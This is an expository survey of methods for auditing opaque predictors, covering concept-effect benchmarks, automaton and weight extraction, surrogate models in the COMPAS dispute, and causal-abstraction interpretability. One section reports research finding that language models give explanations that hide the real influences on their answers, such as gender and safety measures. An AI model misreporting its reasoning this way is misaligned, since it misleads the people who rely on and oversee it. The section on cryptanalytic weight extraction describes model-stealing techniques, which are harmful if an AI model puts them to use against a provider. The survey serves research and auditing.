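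It may also be unclear what should stay the same. If an applicant had gone to a better university, she might have had better jobs later. Changing only the university on her CV gives the direct effect, and also rewriting her work history to match gives the total effect.

*CEBaB* (2022) was the first dataset to test explanation methods against controlled changes to concepts. It pairs short restaurant reviews with versions in which people changed one of four concepts. The change in a model's output between the two versions serves as the reference, and a good explanation method should predict it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues report in *LIBERTy* (2026) that many popular methods did no better on this test than simply comparing reviews with matching concepts. They also point out that a human edit only approximates what the reviewer would have written, so the reference contains errors.

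### Comparing a model's stated reasons with measured effects

Measured concept effects can be used to check the reasons that language models often give for their answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in most trials and personal traits or skills in more than 80%, but never mentioned gender.

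Matton and colleagues measure a concept's effect by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change, averaged over the possible changes. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. Swapping the genders gives an effect of 0.42. The researchers then calculate how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. They define the explanations' faithfulness as the correlation between these rates and the measured effects across the concepts in a question.

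If the effects of changing age and skills in the nursing example were only 0.02 and 0.05, the correlation would be about −0.97, because the explanations would mention the weak influences and omit the strong one. But the correlation ignores the overall level of the rates. A model that mentioned three concepts 0%, 10% and 20% of the time would get the same correlation as one that mentioned them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The individual effects and rates are therefore more informative than the correlation.

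To apply this to whole datasets, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in each question, rewrite the question and judge which concepts an explanation cites. Because sampling many answers is expensive, they also fit a statistical model, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. This makes estimates from few samples more stable, but it could understate the effect of an unusually influential concept.

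They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the findings may not apply to current systems. The method also can't expose a hidden influence if the second language model leaves it off its list of concepts.

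### Texts written from a known causal model

To avoid relying on edited text, Toker and colleagues built three datasets of CVs, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about violence at work, controlling how every text is generated. Each dataset has a structural causal model with at least eight concepts. A program draws random noise and calculates the values of the concepts, which GPT-4o turns into a text of about 300 words. GPT-4o also receives a template and some personal details about the supposed author to make the texts more varied and realistic.

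To produce a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the noise the same and recalculates the concepts that depend on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the same template and personal details, with random sampling turned off. This text is a structural counterfactual, which is exact for this artificial process. But a small change in a prompt can alter unrelated wording even without random sampling, and the benchmark counts the consequences of those alterations as part of the concept's effect.

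Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five models. One method uses a language model to rewrite the text. Matching methods search for an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. The scores below are averages over the models and datasets. An error of 0 is perfect, and the last column shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes.

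| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Rewriting ordered the effects about as well as chance. An earlier study, however, had found that rewriting beat matching on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at imitating the human edits that *CEBaB* uses as its reference. Their benchmark may favour matching, because the candidate texts come from the same artificial process as the reference. Real CVs do not come from a known causal model, so neither benchmark shows which method would work better on them.

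Even the best method can miss a protected attribute. Work experience, education and race were the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of CVs. Rewriting and the best matching method both identified work experience and education, but one gave socioeconomic status instead of race and the other gave age.

These effects include changes that the intervention causes in other concepts. In the CV dataset, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing gender can therefore change the qualifications in the CV, so a predictor that used no sign of gender could still show a gender effect. To test whether the predictor uses gender itself, an auditor would need a counterfactual that holds the qualifications fixed.

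Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they did not train on the datasets, respond less to race, gender and age than the models they did train, probably because of deliberate mitigation by the developers. A simpler explanation is that these two models were never exposed to the artificial relationships between those attributes and the outcomes. GPT-4o also broke the pattern when predicting violence against nurses, where it responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models. Its predicted probabilities changed by a total of 0.72, compared with a true effect of 0.48.

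## Recovering finite-state machines, network weights and readable surrogates

Even if no efficient method can recover every neural network from its outputs, an investigator can often make progress by assuming that the predictor has a particular form, such as a machine with a few states or a network built from one simple kind of unit. Where no such assumption is safe, the investigator can still fit a readable model to the predictor's outputs, but that model may compute them differently.

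### Finding the states of a machine

A finite-state machine, or automaton, reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it from its current state to the next, and the state it ends in determines its answer. For example, a lender's software might read an account's history month by month, with P for a payment and M for a missed one, and permanently flag any account with two misses in a row.

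An investigator who doesn't know this rule can recover it with L*, an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* asks two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the machine's answer to one sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine always gives the same answers as the real one, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. For the lender's software, L* runs as follows:

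1. L* submits an empty history, P and M. The software flags none of them, so L* proposes a machine with one state that never flags anyone.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample MM. A further miss triggers a flag after M but not after an empty history, so these two histories must lead to different states. L* adds a column to its table for the answer after one more miss.
3. L* extends each history that represents a new state by P and by M, and repeats this until no extension produces a new row.

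| History | Flagged? | Flagged after one more miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No |
| P | No | No |
| M | No | Yes |
| MP | No | No |
| MM | Yes | Yes |
| MMP | Yes | Yes |
| MMM | Yes | Yes |

The table has three different rows, so L* proposes a machine with three states: no recent miss, one recent miss, and flagged. MP has the same row as an empty history, so a payment after a single miss returns the account to the first state. The next equivalence query finds no error, so L* has recovered the rule from 11 different histories.

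The table works because, in the smallest machine that follows the rule, two histories lead to the same state exactly when every continuation gets the same answer after both. Logs may not contain the continuations needed to distinguish two states. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard. L* instead chooses its own sequences, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

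A neural network can be used to answer membership queries, but not to check directly whether a proposed automaton matches it. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates this check, the equivalence query, for recurrent networks, which update a list of internal numbers after each symbol. The method divides the possible values of these numbers into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rough automaton. When this automaton and the one proposed by L* give different results for a sequence, the method runs the network on that sequence. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method divides a region further.

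This requires access to the network's internals, because the numbers are its activations. It also doesn't guarantee a match with the network, since the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from it. An investigator who can only query the network would have to look for counterexamples by trying sequences, such as random ones.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 randomly generated automata and recovered the exact automaton in 36 cases, with a limit of 30 seconds each. They also trained a network to recognize sequences with balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited nesting. With each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. Their method reached eight levels in 400 seconds, while random sampling reached two.

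The counterexamples were sometimes more useful than the automaton. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. They found no such mistake in 400 seconds by random sampling. But the extraction failed. The last automaton L* produced had 134 states and predicted the network's answers hardly better than chance. The network had apparently learned something too complicated for a small automaton, so the assumption that made recovery feasible was false.

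### Testing whether a model keeps track of its state

An investigator who knows the true automaton can check a model against it without extracting one from the model. A common check is whether the model's next symbol is legal, but a model can pass it having learned almost none of the automaton's structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

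They propose two stricter tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the model allows after one but not the other are the right ones. In the lender's software, a model that treated P and MP differently would fail the compression test, and one that treated P and M alike would fail the distinction test.

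Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models of taxi routes in Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi records. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first dataset used the shortest route for each trip (2.9 million sequences), the second used the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic (31 million), and the third used random walks (91 million). They trained two transformers on each dataset, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analysed the better of the two.

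The models seemed to know the city. For pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn was legal. The stricter tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
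|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Precision is how often two states really differ when the model distinguishes them, and recall is how often the model distinguishes two states that really differ. A perfect model would score 1 throughout. For the last column, the researchers replaced one turn in ten, on average, with a random legal turn and let the model continue. Even when they replaced one in a hundred, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell to 69%, so a driver who missed a turn could not have relied on it.

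The compression score is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route in each pair and failed the pair if the model ruled out any of them after the other route. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half of the random-walk model's continuations were wrong. When random detours replaced three in four of its turns, 74% of that model's routes were still valid.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever they fitted, and invented a street only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map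 looked much more like Manhattan. But the algorithm had to produce a single map whether or not the network contained one. The reconstruction therefore shows that the routes don't fit one plausible map, but it doesn't depict anything stored in the network.

The same tests distinguished two Othello models that looked similar on simpler checks. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With 10% detours, 5% of the first model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the second's. Championship games leave out most of the positions that the rules allow, just as shortest routes leave out most of the ways to reach an intersection, so training on such data does less to teach a model that different histories can lead to the same state.

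Eight language models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 0.08 and 0.53 on the compression test in a seating puzzle with three people. GPT-4 scored 0.21, even though it solved every fully specified puzzle. These scores are weak evidence about current models. Later experiments on planetary orbits extended the test's principle to continuous quantities, and the 2026 reply to them attributed part of the network's failure to how it received its inputs. That finding and the success of the synthetic Othello model suggest that the failures come more from data and training choices than from any general limit on transformers.

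### Reading weights from bends in the output

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

Take a network with inputs x and y and one hidden unit, which computes

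f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(0, 2x − y − 1)

If the investigator holds y at 1 and raises x, the output stays at 0.1 until x = 1 and then climbs. With y held at 3, the bend comes at x = 2. The line through these two points is 2x − y − 1 = 0, and its coefficients are the unit's weights and bias. When a network has thousands of inputs, the investigator can instead measure how the slope in each direction changes at a single bend. Here the slope in x rises by 1 and the slope in y falls by 0.5, which gives the same ratio of 2 to −1.

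After recovering the first layer, the investigator can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the next. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that deeper layers are harder to recover because a unit that is switched off near a bend contributes nothing there, so its connection to the next layer can't be seen at that bend. The investigator has to find other bends that belong to the same later-layer unit and combine the information from them.

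Some facts about the weights cannot be recovered because they do not affect any output. The network above gives the same results as 0.1 + 1·max(0, x − 0.5y − 0.5), in which the hidden unit's incoming weights are half as large and its outgoing weight is twice as large. Swapping units in the same layer also leaves the output unchanged. A unit that never switches on produces no bend, so its weights cannot be determined.

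The direction in which a unit switches on matters, but a bend alone does not show it. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend in the same way and differ only by z, a straight line that other units could supply. In the small example, the flat stretch shows where the unit is off, but in a larger network other units usually make the output slope on both sides of the bend.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. They recovered a network with 100,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, from about three million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input. In general, though, the method's running time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural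 Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial growth and demonstrated its techniques on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Recovery is harder when the network returns only a label. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovering networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals for more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, but the networks had learned from pictures of digits and clothes, so the figure may not hold for real images.

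These networks are far smaller than the models companies now deploy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple architectures. The 16-bit numbers common in large models carry only about three significant digits, so rounding can hide the small changes in slope that these attacks depend on.

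With a perfect copy, an investigator who could previously only query the network can inspect its internals, but the individual weights still have no obvious meaning. The copy makes narrow questions easier to answer, because the investigator can calculate exactly how the output responds to each input near any given case. But the method can't identify what kind of program produced the outputs, because it assumes from the start that the program is a ReLU network. It would not have distinguished the lender's formula from a four-entry table.

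### Fitting a readable model to the outputs

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to reproduce a predictor's outputs. An auditor can fit one to logged data, without querying the predictor or knowing its form. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two readable models to the same records. One is fitted to the predictor's scores and the other to actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Each model is a sum of curves, one for each input, with extra terms for pairs of inputs if needed. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for age from the score model's shows the ages at which the predictor assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

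The comparison requires both models to use the same scale. A Chicago police risk score barely rose with actual risk below 350 and rose steeply above it, so Tan and colleagues first transformed the scores to rise steadily with risk. Without this step, unevenness in the scale could be mistaken for a difference in how the predictor uses an input.

They checked the method on scores whose inputs were known. One was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. In the Chicago data, the surrogate showed that the score used the eight inputs the police said it used and ignored eight others, including race and sex.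 The New York test was easy because the true formula was itself a sum of separate terms and the records contained every input it used.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still misrepresent its mechanism when an input is missing. Suppose an auditor of the lender has records of group, income and score, but not postcode. The best-fitting surrogate adds about 0.52 for a high income and subtracts about 0.06 for being in group 1. It accounts for 98% of the variation in scores, although the lender's formula has no term for group.

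An auditor could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a second lender adopted that surrogate as its actual formula, group would be a direct cause of the score. A surrogate that used only income would still account for about 99% of the variation in that lender's scores, so an auditor might conclude that group played no part. A surrogate's accuracy in reproducing outputs is therefore weak evidence about any input whose effect is small compared with the others.

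### What ProPublica found in COMPAS scores

Both mistakes became practical concerns in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Its vendor, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret. ProPublica, a news organization, obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to public criminal records.

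ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the tool's errors by race. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Neither claim shows whether the formula uses race.

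ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants, which is in effect a surrogate. Its inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants who were alike on the other inputs. For the separate violent crime score, they were 77% more likely.

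Tan and colleagues reached a similar result by their own method. Their surrogate assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the recorded outcomes supported. But they also devised a test for missing inputs, based on the idea that if a predictor relies on useful information the auditor lacks, the surrogate and the model of real outcomes should tend to make large errors on the same people. The test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked important inputs to COMPAS, so the racial difference could have arisen in the same way as the lender's false term for group.

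### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to avoid this problem by isolating one term of the formula at a time. The vendor's guide for practitioners gave the violence score as the sum of five terms: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with court orders or supervision. Only the two age terms could lower the score. At any given age, people with no criminal history and no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest scores, because their remaining terms are all zero.

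The lowest scores at each age fell on a curve, not on the straight line expected if age had the constant effect the guide described. Each additional year lowered the general score by 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. An additional year changed the violence score about eight times as much at 20 as at 60.

This method works even when unrecorded answers are correlated with age, because it relies only on people for whom those answers add nothing. It assumes that such people exist at most ages, which Rudin and colleagues could check only for the inputs they had. The curve also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, which are the same for people with no earlier arrests.

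The curve showed a weakness in ProPublica's regression, which had sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both ages fall in the middle band. According to the curve, that six-year difference corresponds to about 0.34 points of the general raw score. A regression that treats the two ages as equal can wrongly attribute part of this gap to race.

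### How much remained for race and criminal history

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For the general score, it lowered the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of a more flexible model from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

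The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, the linear model's improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points between Black defendants and everyone else, which is as large as the effect of a four-year age difference for a young adult. The improvement looks small mainly because the models predict the remainder so badly. However, a gap of that size would not prove that the formula uses race, because unrecorded answers could produce it.

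After removing the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between prior charges and the general score. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. They suspected that officials had entered wrong data or left some out. The researchers' own records may instead have been wrong, since ProPublica had found people matched to the wrong records in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

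Replying for Northpointe, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza called the equation in the guide a "clearly informal description" that was never meant to cover how the formula transforms its variables (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). In saying this, they came close to conceding that age has a curved effect. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear, so at least part of the apparent weakness had come from using the wrong input.

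The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues had described it as using up to 137 variables. equivant had already stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 concern defendants' needs. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137. The counts may differ partly because the formula combines several answers into a single subscale.

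None of this settled whether COMPAS relies on proxies for race. Race does not appear in the published equation, but the researchers lacked the 12 answers about education and work and the 10 about substance abuse. One of those questions asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. If answers to it differ by race, the formula could produce a racial gap among people of the same age and criminal history without using race. Running the software on edited questionnaires would show how much each answer affects the score. Applying those weights to the real answers of Black and white defendants would show how large a gap they create.

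## What access to the network's internals adds

Running a predictor on edited inputs shows how each input affects the score, but not how the predictor calculates it. For example, a network that adds x and y and then adds z gives the same totals as one that adds y and z and then adds x. An investigator with internal access can tell the two apart by changing values inside the network while it runs.

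The standard framework for such tests is causal abstraction. The investigator proposes a small causal model of the network's computation, called the high-level model, and matches its variables to parts of the network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if changing those parts has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variables.

### Copying a value from one run into another

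Suppose the high-level model first computes S = x + y and then the total S + z, and the investigator suspects that a particular unit holds S. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, which *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the base and the source. The investigator runs the network on the source and records the unit's activation, then runs the network on the base with the unit's activation replaced by the recorded one.

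Let the base be (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source (10, 20, 30). If the unit holds x + y, the altered run adds the source's x + y, which is 30, to the base's z, which is 3. The result is 33, which supports the hypothesis. If the unit holds y + z instead, the altered run gives 1 + 50 = 51, which refutes it. A second test could use the source (2, 1, 30), where x + y is still 3, so any change in the output from 6 would refute the hypothesis.

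Some interventions are uninformative. With the source (4, 5, 6), the altered run gives 12 whether the unit holds x + y or y + z. The investigator therefore needs many pairs of inputs. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of altered runs in which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts.

### Learning where a variable is stored

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds 0.6S + 0.8z and another holds 0.8S − 0.6z. Copying either unit alone would transfer a mixture of S and z. But 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals S. The investigator can therefore convert the two activations into S and z, replace only S, and convert back. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (10, 20, 30), the output is again 33.

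Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns this conversion, called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works:

1. The investigator chooses a high-level model, a layer of the network, and how many of the converted values to assign to each variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the high-level model supplies the output that should follow an interchange.
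3. Training adjusts the alignment map, but not the network, until the altered runs give those outputs as often as possible.
4. The investigator measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The map must be reversible so that the investigator can turn the altered values back into activations. The original method uses a rotation, like the conversion in the example.

### Finding the part of the network that does the work

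Circuit discovery starts from the network instead of a proposed algorithm. A circuit is a set of units and connections that reproduces a behaviour by itself. For example, researchers have looked for the circuit that lets a language model complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One measure of success is circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. Once the error is low, the investigator tries to work out what each unit in the circuit computes.

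All but the smallest networks have too many possible circuits to search exhaustively. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 18 connections, so it has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of connections. With 300 connections, there would be more subsets than atoms in the observable universe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that existing methods instead assess components individually. This can miss backups, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing.

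### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network of that size to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They could then test every circuit, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR. They also proposed two algorithms, searched the network for places that matched either one, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

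As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

Incompatible explanations of a network can both pass tests that copy units from one run into another. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate units and adds them all in its last step. Copying the x and y units together gives the result predicted by the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first. Copying the y and z units together gives the result predicted by the hypothesis that it adds y and z first. Both hypotheses pass every such test, though the network never adds only two of the numbers.

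The exclusive-or counts are high partly because the test is easy. Apart from some added noise, there are only four combinations of inputs, so many parts of the network can get them all right. Circuits that differ by only one harmless connection also count as separate. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

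One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. An engineer may only want to predict and control the network's outputs, and several explanations might serve equally well.

Narrowing the candidates to a single explanation requires stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest circuit, but found that this still left more than one. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger form of abstraction in which each step of the high-level model, not only its response to interventions, must correspond to a part of the network. They do not yet know how often it applies in practice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to compare explanations that are only partly right.

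### When the alignment map solves the task

The choice of alignment map can matter as much as the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
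- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.

Because each input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the base and source inputs in full, compute the algorithm's output after the interchange, and select activations that make the network produce it. The network contributes little beyond a record of its input and a way to produce an output.

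Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. With a flexible map, an untrained, randomly initialized network matched a sensible algorithm in more than 80% of interchanges, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the task about who receives the mango, randomly initialized language models matched an algorithm with near-perfect accuracy, and small models that never learned the task could also be matched to an algorithm for it.

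The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training data. An investigator should therefore check for this weakness by testing a map on inputs unlike those used to train it.

Another useful check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper recommends treating explanations of networks as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and testing them against explicit alternatives.

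Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, also makes false matches harder. In the mango task, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) favours linear maps because later parts of a network can probably use information more easily if a linear function can extract it. It reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. A linear map could still miss a variable that a network uses.

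### A false sign of discrimination

Even a rotation can combine unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* describes an English language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. An added unit records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's outputs. An alignment map can combine this unit with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Copying the supposed gender variable then changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

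An auditor of a hiring model could make the same mistake. Suppose one unit holds an applicant's score, which is 5 for both a man and a woman. A second unit holds −1 for the man and 1 for the woman, but affects nothing. The alignment map converts the two activations into their sum and difference. The woman's sum is 6, and so is the man's difference. Copying her sum into his run while keeping his difference sets the first unit to 6 and the second to 0, so his score rises from 5 to 6. The auditor might conclude that the model favours women, even though deleting the second unit would not change anybody's score.

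The researchers found such false features in pretrained language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps they used were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a feature the network uses must pass interchange tests, but passing does not prove that the network uses it. In the hiring example, the auditor could have discovered the error without access to the network's internals, by changing the signals of gender in the application and seeing that the score stayed at 5.

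### Testing for a world model by intervention

Researchers also use interventions to argue that an agent has a model of its world. They may find activations that seem to represent the board in a game, alter them, and check whether the agent now plays as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning. The test requires the agent to behave well after interventions on its supposed model, and they consider assuming this practically equivalent to assuming that the agent already has a causal world model.

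This objection is strongest against arguments that assume the agent is consistent. An experiment that measures consistency, and could find it absent, does not reason in a circle. Richens and colleagues' other concern is harder to dismiss. When researchers train a map from activations to board positions, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the map or both. The untrained language models are an example, since the map must have supplied most of the solution there. Recovering a world model from an agent's choices avoids this problem because it involves no trained map, but it requires a capable agent with known goals.

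### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels of causal questions to decide how much an internal experiment can show. Their main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
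| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a request it answered | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same change would work for other requests |

The first row is a common source of exaggerated claims. Earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals, such as the subject of the request. Similarly, an auditor who can predict race from a hiring model's activations has not shown that the model uses race to rank applicants.

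Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a long list. A successful autoencoder shows that one list can reconstruct the activations, but a different list might do so equally well. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. This check also provides evidence of association, and the descriptions can score well even on random structure. Circuit discovery provides stronger evidence because it involves removing parts of the network, but it shows only the effect of removing them in a particular way on the prompts tested.

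They regard most claims in the third row as unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This view is too pessimistic about changes to activations, because an investigator can rerun the same prompt with the altered activations and see the result. It is more reasonable for changes to human concepts, because the investigator may not know which activations would have changed if, for example, the request had been ruder.

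### When learned parts keep their meaning

Methods for finding features often recover a group of activations that together represent a concept, but do not determine the individual values within the group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) calls such a group a block and examines when intervening on one has the same meaning in different representations.

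In the adding network with three separate units, the units for x and y form one block, which determines x + y, and the unit for z forms another. If the first block stored x + y and x − y instead of x and y, copying the whole block would still transfer x + y and leave z unchanged, but copying only one of its units might have a different effect.

But if the first block held x + z and y, copying it would also copy the source's z. To change x + y without changing z, the investigator would have to choose the new activations based on the current z, so the block would no longer represent a variable they could set independently.

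Zaghw and colleagues generalise these examples. They prove that reversible changes within blocks preserve every abstraction built on those blocks, as does moving the blocks' units to new positions, provided the investigator tracks which units belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one possible abstraction, though it may leave a given abstraction intact. In a small experiment with artificial data, they transferred interventions between separately trained networks and approximately preserved the intended effects.

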